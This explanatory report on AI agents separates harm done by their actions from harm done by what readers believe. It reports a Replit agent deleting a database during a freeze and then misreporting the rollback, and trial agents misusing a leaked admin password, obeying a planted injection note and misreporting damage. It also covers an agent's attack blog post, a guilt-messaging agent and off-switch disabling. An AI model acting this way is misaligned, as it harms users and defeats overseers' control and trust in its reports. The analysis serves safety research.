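# Harms from what an AI agent does and harms from what its outputs are taken to mean

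## What an AI agent is and how its text becomes an action or a message

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can call tools, such as a web browser or a database, whereas a plain chatbot only replies in text. People use agents to write software, answer customers and buy things online. An agent can do harm by changing something, such as by deleting a file or spending money. It can also do harm without changing anything, if someone reads what it wrote and believes something false as a result. "Execution harm" and "interpretive harm" are working labels for the two, not established terms. A well-known incident in July 2025 involved both.

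### The Replit incident

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent about 100 hours that month building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want in a chat. He posted about the project daily on X, and on July 18 he wrote that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the live app's real records. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible."

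According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every version of the data was gone anyway. But the rollback worked, and Lemkin got his data back.

Several well-known details of this story appear in the agent's chat replies: the figures of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, the explanation that the agent "panicked", and the name of the command it ran, "npm run db:push". The same system produced the false statement about the rollback, so these replies are weak evidence on their own. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted his full prompts, and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project. The evidence is stronger for the deletion, which Masad confirmed, and for the recovery. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026),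 which examines what an insurer could establish about the case, recommends relying on logs, backups and the state of the database rather than the agent's account.

Lemkin said the agent lied, though he sometimes put the word in quotation marks. Masad attributed the wrong answer to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation, which would be enough to produce a confident wrong answer without any intent to deceive. Whether or not the agent meant to deceive him, Lemkin would have lost the same records if he had believed the answer and given up.

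The deletion removed the records regardless of what anyone read or believed. The agent's statement about the rollback altered no records and could hurt Lemkin only by persuading him to stop looking for a remedy that existed. According to SaaStr, the false information "nearly prevented data recovery", so this part of the incident was mostly a near miss. The Stack was less sympathetic, since Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin partly conceded the point when he told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

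According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default and cannot restore a production database, which requires a separate procedure. An agent that gave a user today roughly the answer Lemkin got, that the ordinary rollback will not restore a production database, would be correct. Whether a statement misleads depends on facts outside it, which can change while the wording stays the same.

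### Where the text goes

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can only write, so it cannot act on a database or a bank account directly. AI Weirdness, a blog about the oddities of machine learning, describes an agent as a text generator whose output skips the window where a user would review it and "goes straight into another program". One of the blog's examples is buying a sofa with the user's credit card. If a chatbot writes "order the grey sofa", the text only appears on the user's screen, but if software passes an equivalent line to a shop's checkout along with the card details, that places the order.

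That line is a tool call, which is text from the model that another program carries out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model.

Researchers do not agree on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term still has no widely accepted definition. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no test and treated agency as a matter of degree. They listed four characteristics that raise it:

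- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out the method
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness
- long-term planning

Directness of impact matters most for the distinction between the two harms. When a person has to approve or copy out every command, someone reads the text before a machine runs it. Without that person, some of the text can take effect without convincing anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, likewise identifies the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI as agents' ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

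In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small language models access to the databases of an invented shop. Their agent was simple enough to show the whole process. It had three tools: one to list what was in the database, one called "run" to send it a statement, and one called "report" to deliver a final account of the work.

A trial might start with a request to clean up "staging", the shop's test area. The model writes the name of a tool and a database statement. The surrounding software reads this text and, if the tool is "run", passes the statement to the database engine, which executes or rejects it. The result comes back to the model as text, the model writes its next call, and this repeats for at most 15 turns. If all goes well, the loop ends with a report.

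The effect of text sent through "run" depends on the program that receives it, not on the intention behind it. Suppose an agent begins a transaction, deletes the orders table, and then undoes the transaction. The table survives on PostgreSQL and SQLite, but it is lost on MySQL and MariaDB because they make changes permanent just before deleting a table, so the undo can't restore it. A badly formatted tool call can also fail even when the intention is sensible, and 35 trials ended because the model had written one.

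Text sent through "report", by contrast, needs a reader, meaning any person or system that interprets an output and responds to what it takes the output to mean. Kaya and colleagues checked the reports against the actual state of the database. The agent had done damage in 739 trials. In 123 of those it never delivered a report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. Of the 616 reports it wrote, at least 26, or about 4 percent, missed the change or denied it. The true number may be higher, because nobody reread the reports that had passed the automatic check. The trials also used small models running on one laptop, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a leading commercial agent would misreport.

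Still, the arrangement makes it easy to separate the harm done by the agent's actions from the harm done by its report. A bad report left the person in charge with a wrong idea of what needed restoring, or no idea, but it did not add to the damage in the database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users tend to trust wrong outputs that sound fluent and confident, so people are not well placed to catch a bad report by reading it carefully.

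The reader can also be another machine. In one task, Kaya and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the shop's recent support notes, and planted a note telling "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first. On the four database engines that support the SQL query language most fully, agents that had read the note followed it in 35 to 48 percent of trials. The note was only a message, and it could affect the database only if an agent treated it as an instruction and turned it into a tool call.

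### Who sets the limits and who checks

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its permissions, such as a shop that puts a customer service agent on its website. In the Replit case, Lemkin and Replit shared this role, since Lemkin set the agent to work and Replit's platform determined what it could access. Lemkin did not know that his app used one database for both testing and live data, and according to SaaStr, Replit's design gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

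A grant is the set of actions that the user or operator has authorised. The shop might let its agent refund up to 50 dollars and require a human for anything above that. An agent can be able to do things outside its grant, and many incidents happen when it does them. Lemkin's freeze withdrew all authorisation, but it was only an instruction in a chat, so the agent's connection to the database still worked as before.

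Kaya and colleagues produced the same gap on purpose. They gave agents a restricted database account and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agent encountered the password in 106 of the main trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly to make a change that the user had asked for and the restricted account could not make. The database enforced its rules correctly throughout, because the password was valid. This fits the view in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures that includes the Replit case. The catalogue attributes such failures to whole systems, in which the model's behaviour does damage in combination with credentials, tool access and the authority that people have delegated to it.

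A limit of 50 dollars is easy to write down and for a payment program to enforce. It is much less obvious how to write a similar limit on what the shop's agent tells customers about their right to a refund.

Operators can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions from affecting outside systems. For example, someone who wants help with a household budget could give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet and keep the original somewhere else, so that nothing is lost if the agent wrecks the copy. AI Weirdness notes that an agent is no longer in a sandbox if it can email real people or post on other people's websites.

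A monitor is a person or program that checks an agent's actions, messages or reasoning and can flag or stop them. For example, an office manager might read each email an agent drafts before it goes out. AI companies run automated monitors on the agents they use internally, some of which may have access to production code or to the models themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how this monitoring can fail. Some activity may be exempt, the rules that assign activity to monitors may send risky activity to a weaker one, or the records may be incomplete.

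An evaluation is a planned test of how a model or agent behaves, with a rule for scoring it. A driving test is an everyday equivalent, with a set route, an examiner and a marking sheet. The scoring rule determines what the test can detect. Kaya and colleagues scored damage by comparing the database before and after each trial, and never counted the agent's own account as evidence. That works well for deletions, but scoring the agent's reports was harder. Their program mainly searched each report for the name of the changed item, and it flagged 49 reports as omitting or denying the damage. The researchers read those 49 and found that 23 were accurate. Some of these false alarms were reports that correctly named the deleted table and then mentioned that a different table was untouched.

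Replit's repairs after the incident show that different safeguards can address different harms. Masad announced that the platform would separate development databases from production ones, which blocks the deletion, but the agent can still give a wrong answer about backups. He also announced that the agent would have to search Replit's documentation, which makes a wrong answer less likely but would not have stopped the command. A third change, a mode for planning and chat only, prevents the agent from altering the app but keeps the channel through which Lemkin got the false answer. The rollback reversed the deletion and, by working, also proved the agent's statement false, though only because Lemkin did not take that statement as final. Which safeguards against harmful actions also protect people from harmful statements, and vice versa?

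## How the two kinds of harm are defined and where the line blurs

The Replit incident divides easily into two parts because the deletion came first and the false statement came afterwards. In other cases a single output causes both kinds of harm, and separating them requires a definition. This report classifies each harm by how the agent caused it, regardless of whether the output looked like a command or a sentence.

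Let H(a, b) stand for the expected harm when the agent takes action a and readers hold beliefs b. Expected harm is an average over what might happen, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 dollars counts as 10 dollars. The baseline values, a₀ and b₀, are what the agent would have done and what readers would have believed if nothing had gone wrong. The values a₁ and b₁ describe what happened instead. Then:

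- Execution harm is H(a₁, b₀) − H(a₀, b₀). The action changes and beliefs stay at their baseline.
- Interpretive harm is H(a₀, b₁) − H(a₀, b₀). Beliefs change and the action stays at its baseline.

Sending a message is an action in the everyday sense, but in this notation it counts towards b to the extent that it changes what readers believe, and towards a to the extent that it does anything else, such as filling up a mailbox. Harm can be interpretive even when the belief involved is true, as when an agent publishes someone's home address and a stalker reads it.

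### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers who study causation often want to know how much of an effect comes through one route rather than another. They draw the routes as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which can lead the security company to call. Disabling the alarm affects whether the company calls, but not whether there is a burglar. In the graph for an AI agent, one arrow runs directly from the agent's behaviour to the harm, and a second route goes through what readers believe.

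The standard way to separate such routes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher compares patients with and without the drug while keeping their aspirin intake the same. To find the indirect effect, the researcher withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken on the drug.

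If we replace aspirin with readers' beliefs in Pearl's example, the direct effect becomes execution harm and the indirect effect becomes interpretive harm. Another of Pearl's examples already involves beliefs. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision would do without the competitor's reaction, while a firm considering a bluff wants to know what would happen if the competitor believed the firm had made a decision that it hadn't.

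Pearl calls a drug's direct effect "controlled" when the researcher sets one aspirin dose for everybody, and "natural" when each patient keeps the dose they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a normal aspirin dose is not zero. The definitions of the two harms use the natural version, with beliefs held at whatever they would normally have been.

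### An invented example with an allergy record

In a hypothetical clinic, an agent maintains the patient records, and one patient is allergic to penicillin. Software keeps the drug cabinet locked against any drug on the patient's allergy list, without anyone reading the list. A nurse also asks the patient about allergies before giving any drug.

The agent can go wrong in two ways. It can delete the allergy from the record, and it can post a message saying that someone has "verified" the patient's allergies, in which case the nurse skips the question. Count the harm as 1 if the patient has a serious reaction and 0 otherwise, so that expected harm is simply the probability of a reaction. Suppose the patient has a 20 percent chance of receiving penicillin and reacting if both precautions fail, and suppose the nurse's question catches 95 percent of those cases. That gives four values:

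| | The nurse asks as usual | The nurse believes "verified" and skips the question |
|---|---|---|
| The record is correct | 0 | 0 |
| The allergy is missing | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The execution harm is 0.01 and the interpretive harm is 0, but the total is 0.20. The remaining 0.19 arises only when the record is wrong and the nurse has also stopped checking.

Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. To find that indirect effect here, we start with both failures and correct only the nurse's belief, which lowers the harm from 0.20 to 0.01, a change of −0.19. The direct effect is 0.01, so the total effect is 0.01 − (−0.19) = 0.20. The total effect also equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The indirect effect is 0, and correcting only the record changes the harm by −0.20, so the total is again 0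 − (−0.20) = 0.20.

Both calculations are right, but the first attributes 0.19 of the harm to the message and the second attributes none. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, where a change has the same effect whatever the values of the other variables. The clinic example isn't linear, because a nurse's question helps only if there is an error to catch.

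Safety testers can underestimate the risk if they test the two kinds of harm separately. A team that deleted allergy records in a clinic with careful nurses would measure a harm of 0.01, and a team that posted false messages in a clinic with correct records would measure 0. Their results would add up to a twentieth of the real risk. Adding up the harm that each safeguard prevents on its own overstates the benefit. A safeguard that blocks the deletion prevents 0.20 of harm and one that blocks the message prevents 0.19, which together is nearly twice the harm there was to prevent.

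Lemkin's case is similar. Telling someone that their data is gone forever does little damage if they haven't lost any data. Taken literally, the definition implies that the agent's false statement about the rollback caused no interpretive harm by itself, which is awkward because the case looks like a textbook example. It seems better to report the harm that the action and the statement caused together as a third quantity than to count it as only one kind.

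Any figure for either harm also depends on the baseline, meaning what readers normally do. If the nurses at this clinic had already stopped asking about allergies, the deletion alone would do 0.20 of harm and the "verified" message would add none. The agent's execution harm would be twenty times larger for the same deletion. Whoever gives a figure should therefore state the baseline they assumed.

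This example also depends on the locked cabinet. If a doctor had to read the allergy list instead, the deletion would also cause harm through a belief, because the doctor would think the patient had no allergies. People read databases, so corrupting one can be an execution harm, an interpretive harm or both, depending on what is connected to it.

### Separating one route from the others

When there are several routes, Pearl's more general tool is the path-specific effect. The researcher picks some arrows in the graph and lets the change travel only along them. Everything else keeps the value it would have had without the change. In a clinic, this would separate the harm that passes through the doctor's reading of the record from harm that passes through the cabinet or the nurse.

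*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this tool into a way of training agents. The paper deals with "delicate state", a part of the world that is easy to damage on purpose and for which the right outcome is hard to specify, such as a person's political beliefs. Its method rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state, so designers don't have to specify which beliefs the agent should encourage.

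Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in. For the modified agent, they calculated the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gained nothing and the agent took the long path. If the person ended up in the river for some other reason, the modified agent took the short path.

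The same method could apply to a reader's beliefs. Suppose a company rewards its support agent whenever a customer closes a complaint. The agent could earn the reward by fixing the problem or by falsely telling the customer that it had. If the reward left out the part that came from changing the customer's beliefs, the agent would earn nothing by lying.

But removing the incentive to cause a harm doesn't always remove the harm. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever they see. Under the modified objective, the recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training, and users' preferences drifted less but still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that it tends to survive unintended influence. A reader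 who trusts whatever an agent writes isn't stable. Masad attributed the Replit statement to the agent lacking the right documentation, and that kind of error can happen without any incentive.

These effects are also hard to measure. Pearl points out that the natural direct effect depends on what the same patient would have done both with and without the drug, and an ordinary experiment shows only one of the two. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single step, the path-specific effects they need can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions, which a simulation can supply. So a tester with a simulated clinic could work out the four numbers in the table, but an investigator looking at a real incident usually has to judge what readers would otherwise have believed.

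### Similar distinctions in law and AI research

An older and more familiar distinction separates harm that someone causes directly from harm that results from someone else's choice. The law of war uses a detailed version of it to decide when a civilian counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains the main test, under which the civilian's act must bring about the harm "in one causal step". Building up an army's capacity to do harm is not enough, even if the harm couldn't have happened without it. Delay and distance make no difference, so mines, timers and attacks on computer networks can all be direct.

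Execution harm is similar in one respect, since a deletion that an agent schedules for next month is as much an execution harm as one it carries out now. But harm that passes through a person's free choice is different from harm that passes through a person's belief. If an agent switches off a shop's alarm and a burglar breaks in that night, the burglar made a free choice, yet he may never have read anything the agent wrote. The nurse in the allergy example was misled by something she read, but she never chose to hurt anyone. The direct-or-indirect test is mainly useful for deciding who is responsible, and less useful for deciding whether a safeguard should block a command or correct a reader.

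*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers for testing AI systems. They are the system's own capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider systems such as the economy. The layers describe what an evaluator examines, and the same harm can show up in all three, so execution harm can't simply be matched to the first layer and interpretive harm to the second. One of the paper's examples of misinformation is an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the US stock market briefly fell. An evaluator could study whether a system produces such images, whether people believe them, or how they affect trust in the news. The paper also describes the boundaries between the layers as gradual.

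*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) later compared 1,901 real incidents with the filings of the companies involved to see whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. It sorted the incidents by the layer where the harm first arose. Its breakdown, which leaves out seven incidents, has 1,107 at the capability layer (about 58 percent), 472 in human interaction (about 25 percent) and 315 at the systemic layer (about 17 percent).

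The study's capability layer covers both kinds of harm, so the 58 percent figure is not the share of incidents that were execution harms. Under the study's rules, the layer includes wrong outputs that harmed the person they were about, which would cover many false statements about people. It also includes an Amazon warehouse accident in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, which had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

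A different rule in the same study comes much closer to the distinction between these two kinds of harm. When Allmendinger and colleagues classified the type of risk, they separated wrong information that misled someone from "a wrong action or function", such as "an agent deleting files". This suggests that other researchers have found a similar line workable. Two language models did most of the coding, and they agreed more closely on the type of risk (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90) than on the layer (0.73 to 0.80). Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and has a maximum of 1.

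The study's main results combine both types of harm with attacks on AI systems in a group of 796 "system failures". But false or misleading information was about as common in the study as a group of 169 incidents that harmed society at large, so it probably accounts for about 170 of the 1,901 incidents. That figure is weak evidence of how common interpretive harm is in general, because the study covers only companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which leaves out OpenAI. The study also underrepresents deliberate misuse, which includes a lot of fraud and impersonation. Misuse makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents that the researchers first collected but only 8 percent of those they analysed.

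The closest match in the research on agents is the distinction between content safety and action safety. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) define content harm as a function of the output alone, and action harm as a mismatch between the authority an agent uses and the authority the user granted. Execution harm depends only on the damage, so an agent that deletes the wrong table with full permission causes execution harm but not action harm in their sense.

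Content harm and interpretive harm differ more. Li and Zhao hold that the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it and whatever system surrounds it. The surroundings matter a great deal under the causal definition. For example, the word "verified" was harmless in the clinic when the records were correct, but dangerous when the allergy was missing from them. Li and Zhao's definition works well for content such as instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous in almost any setting, but less well for a false statement that hurts only the people who rely on it. They list the exact boundary between content and action as an open problem.

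### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to Gizmodo, the chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled this out, but Moffatt didn't follow the link. He booked a flight, and Air Canada employees later told him the airline didn't accept such applications.

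Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and asked for $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal ruled in his favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

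Moffatt's loss is clearly interpretive, and so is the airline's, though the case looks difficult because the chatbot's words cost a company money, much as a bad purchase would. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, and the law firm Lerners lists what that required. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, the statement had to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and the airline had to have made it negligently. Moffatt also had to have relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. If he had not believed the chatbot, he would have had no loss and the airline would have had nothing to pay. If he had clicked the link and believed the policy instead, the chatbot's message would probably have done him no harm.

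The line is less clear for promises that bind a company whether or not anyone relies on them. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts because they do something beyond describing the world. For example, a shop's agent with authority to make contracts might accept an order at a tenth of the proper price. If the law holds the shop to the deal even though the customer never looked at the confirmation, part of the shop's loss would remain even with the customer's beliefs held at their baseline, so that part is execution harm. But a court would still have to decide what the confirmation meant, so someone's interpretation still matters. Where the line falls then depends more on contract law than on AI.

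The decision doesn't settle this. Lawyer Barry Sookman's analysis, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the decision as an incremental step in law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools.

### A message that another agent obeys

In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents often followed a planted note with instructions to delete cancelled orders. If another AI agent had written the note, someone's orders would still be gone, but no human would have been deceived.

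The answer depends on which agent the question is about. This is execution harm for the agent that ran the deletion, but for the agent that wrote the note, the harm passed through a reader and would not have happened if that reader had treated the note as ordinary customer correspondence. The formula can be applied to only one agent at a time, so anyone who counts incidents has to be careful not to list the same deletion twice.

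A command sent to a database differs in practice from a message sent to an agent, although a sceptic could argue that every tool call is a message because a machine reads it. A database accepts only a valid command from an account with the right permissions, whereas an agent can follow an instruction in many different wordings, and its response may depend on who it thinks wrote the instruction. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) includes the identity of the source in its definition of security for an agent. A request to delete something can be legitimate when it comes from an authenticated user, but the same words in a document or on a web page may carry no authority.

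The definition requires only that the agent respond to what it takes the text to mean, whether or not a language model has beliefs in the full sense. Some programs fall between a database and a reader, and for these the line is a matter of degree. A simple email filter that looks for certain words is closer to a database, while a program that trades shares based on news headlines is closer to a reader.

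### A published blog post

AI Weirdness describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source project that didn't allow AI-generated contributions. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, blocked it. The agent then published a blog post that named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Six days later, someone who claimed to be the agent's operator came forward and denied telling it to write such a post.

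Almost all of the harm from the post about Shambaugh depends on people reading it. If nobody had ever read it, he would have lost next to nothing. Its readers include Shambaugh himself, who could be upset by the accusation without believing it, as long as he understood it. The post also looks like an execution harm, because the agent used tools to publish it and left a lasting change in the form of a new page.

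A maintainer has to spend time removing a contribution that breaks the project's rules, even if nobody is misled about where it came from. So in this dispute, the agent probably caused a little execution harm with its unwanted code and a larger interpretive harm with its post.

The post does not fit well with the idea of a single baseline belief. Shambaugh expected that a person who found the post would be confused, and hoped they would ask him about it or look up the background. He was more worried that a future employer might screen his application with an AI system, which could take the post at face value. The variable b therefore has to cover many readers, some of whom will find the post years later, and a careful reader's belief is a poor guide to what the others will believe. The harm is still interpretive, but nobody can measure it on the day the post is published.

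### A flood of emails

The blogger behind AI Weirdness once received six emails from an AI agent within a minute. That is a nuisance whatever the emails are about, and a few thousand of them could bury an important message. The harm comes from text that a person has to look at, but the meaning of the text seems almost irrelevant.

One test for a case like this is to imagine replacing the text with gibberish of the same length. Whatever harm remains is execution harm. Suppose an agent sends an office worker 600 emails and she needs two seconds to delete each one. She loses 20 minutes even if every email is nonsense. Now suppose 30 of them look like real enquiries from customers, and she spends an extra two minutes on each before realising they aren't. She loses another hour only because she believed something false about who was writing to her.

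The first 20 minutes count as execution harm even though she wouldn't have looked at her inbox at all if she didn't believe it might contain something worth reading. She believed that before the agent sent anything, so the belief is part of the baseline, which the definition holds fixed. The two kinds of harm can still be told apart here, although the incident includes some of each.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives an example of each kind of harm. In the first, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for its other users. Nobody reads the queries, so this is purely an execution harm. In the second, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden follow-up messages work, so it sends more and more of them until they amount to harassment. A daily limit on what the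 agent can send would solve most of the first problem but only part of the second, because the messages work by making customers feel guilty, and one or two might be enough.

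## Harm from actions: irreversible changes and used-up resources

Execution harm mainly occurs when an agent changes something that is hard to restore, such as a database, or uses up something people needed for another purpose, such as money or working time.

### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

Some physical damage, such as a smashed vase, can't be undone at all, but most of what agents damage is data, and data loss is usually called irreversible because undoing it would take too much work. Someone who loses a spreadsheet could retype it from paper receipts. She will do that if it takes an hour but not if it takes a year, in which case the spreadsheet is gone for practical purposes. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, similarly defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". Compensation means a later action that makes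 up for the earlier one, such as a refund after a mistaken charge.

One way to write the harm from a change is

D + min(C, L)

where D is the loss before anyone can repair the change, C is the cost of the cheapest repair, and L is the further loss from never repairing it. A change is irreversible when C is greater than L. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's order records. The shop loses 2,000 dollars of sales that day, and it would lose another 50,000 if it never got the records back. With a backup that costs 100 dollars to restore, the harm is 2,100 dollars. If the only alternative is to reconstruct the records by hand for 80,000 dollars, the shop will give up on them and the harm is 52,000. The agent ran the same command in both cases.

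Resource use is harmful when an agent uses up money, computing time or other people's capacity for a result worth less than what the owner gave up. The cost of repair matters here too, but repair rarely helps because the owner has to buy the resource again at full price. If a rented computer runs a pointless loop all night, nobody can recover that computing time. *Revisable by Design* treats time and tokens as sunk costs for this reason. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Resource use can also harm people who never agreed to it, like the other users of the service that the price-monitoring agent slowed down.

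### Measuring side effects in small worlds

Before language-model agents were common, researchers studied side effects in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. An agent earned a reward for a task such as reaching a goal square, and nothing else in the room, such as a vase, affected the reward. Researchers wanted the agent to leave vases alone without having to list each one.

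Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

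Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a robot moves among four squares with two vases beside them. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all 16, since it can always break a vase later. The penalty is the share of these states that it can no longer reach. If it breaks one vase, it loses the 8 states in which that vase is whole, and the penalty is 8/16 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 4 states, and the penalty rises to 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken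 one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocked the agent's way, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner it could not be moved out of. Agents with no penalty, or with the older measure, took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a longer one and pushed the box somewhere they could still move it.

The agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Some versions whose baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break. The remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and to project the later consequences of both.

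Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised the idea. Instead of counting states, they measured how well the agent could still do at a set of other goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty/Scale, where R is the reward for its actual task, Scale is the sum of the scores after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

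Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of four other goals if it did nothing. Pushing a box into a corner lowers one score to 2, so the penalty is 8 and the scale is 40. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.13, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing its task. A two-step detour reduces it by less than 0.01 in the paper's setup, so the agent should take the detour.

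The other goals can be random. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. Turner and colleagues argue that a stuck box or a broken machine gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers actually wanted. They also penalise gains in ability, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better at almost everything. The version that learned by trial and error still disabled the switch, since most of the benefit came too late to show up in a one-step comparison.

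These measures are now mainly of historical interest, though the ideas persist. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from gridworlds with dozens of states to a game with billions, and used only one extra goal. On one task, their agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward with 39 percent of the side effects. On another, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, while a crude penalty on any change removed more, with some loss of reward.

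*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes problems that more computing power wouldn't solve. For example, doing nothing is a bad baseline for measuring the impact of an agent that is driving a car on a highway. Designers also still have to specify which large effects they want to avoid, because some are good or neutral.

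Nobody can list every possible state of a company's servers, so recent work on language-model agents tends to judge actions one at a time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the 2019 penalty but replaced the calculated scores with ratings from overseers, such as smaller models. *POLAR* (2026) grades tool calls by how well the agent could undo them. A call with an exact inverse scores highest, and one that a later action can only partly offset scores lower. Some calls count as reversible only while a condition holds, such as a booking the customer can cancel until Friday. A call scores zero if it uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), POLAR blocks calls that are hard to reverse.

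### Applying these measures to beliefs

Suppose the robot breaks nothing but falsely tells its owner that one of the vases is a worthless copy. In the 16-state example, the penalty is exactly 0, because a state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vases, and the lie changes neither. Attainable utility preservation also gives a penalty of 0, because its scores depend on the same state.

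We could add the owner's belief as another variable with two values, which doubles the number of states to 32. If the robot cannot change her belief back, 16 of those states are out of reach and the penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase. If the robot can take the statement back and she accepts the correction, the penalty returns to 0 in the simplest version of the measure.

Relative reachability can count a changed belief only if someone includes beliefs among the variables. Even then, it penalises telling the truth as heavily as lying. If the robot correctly told the owner that the vase was valuable and she never forgot it, that would also make 16 states unreachable. A robot trained this way would learn to keep quiet. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify which beliefs are good, which is what Farquhar and colleagues were trying to avoid.

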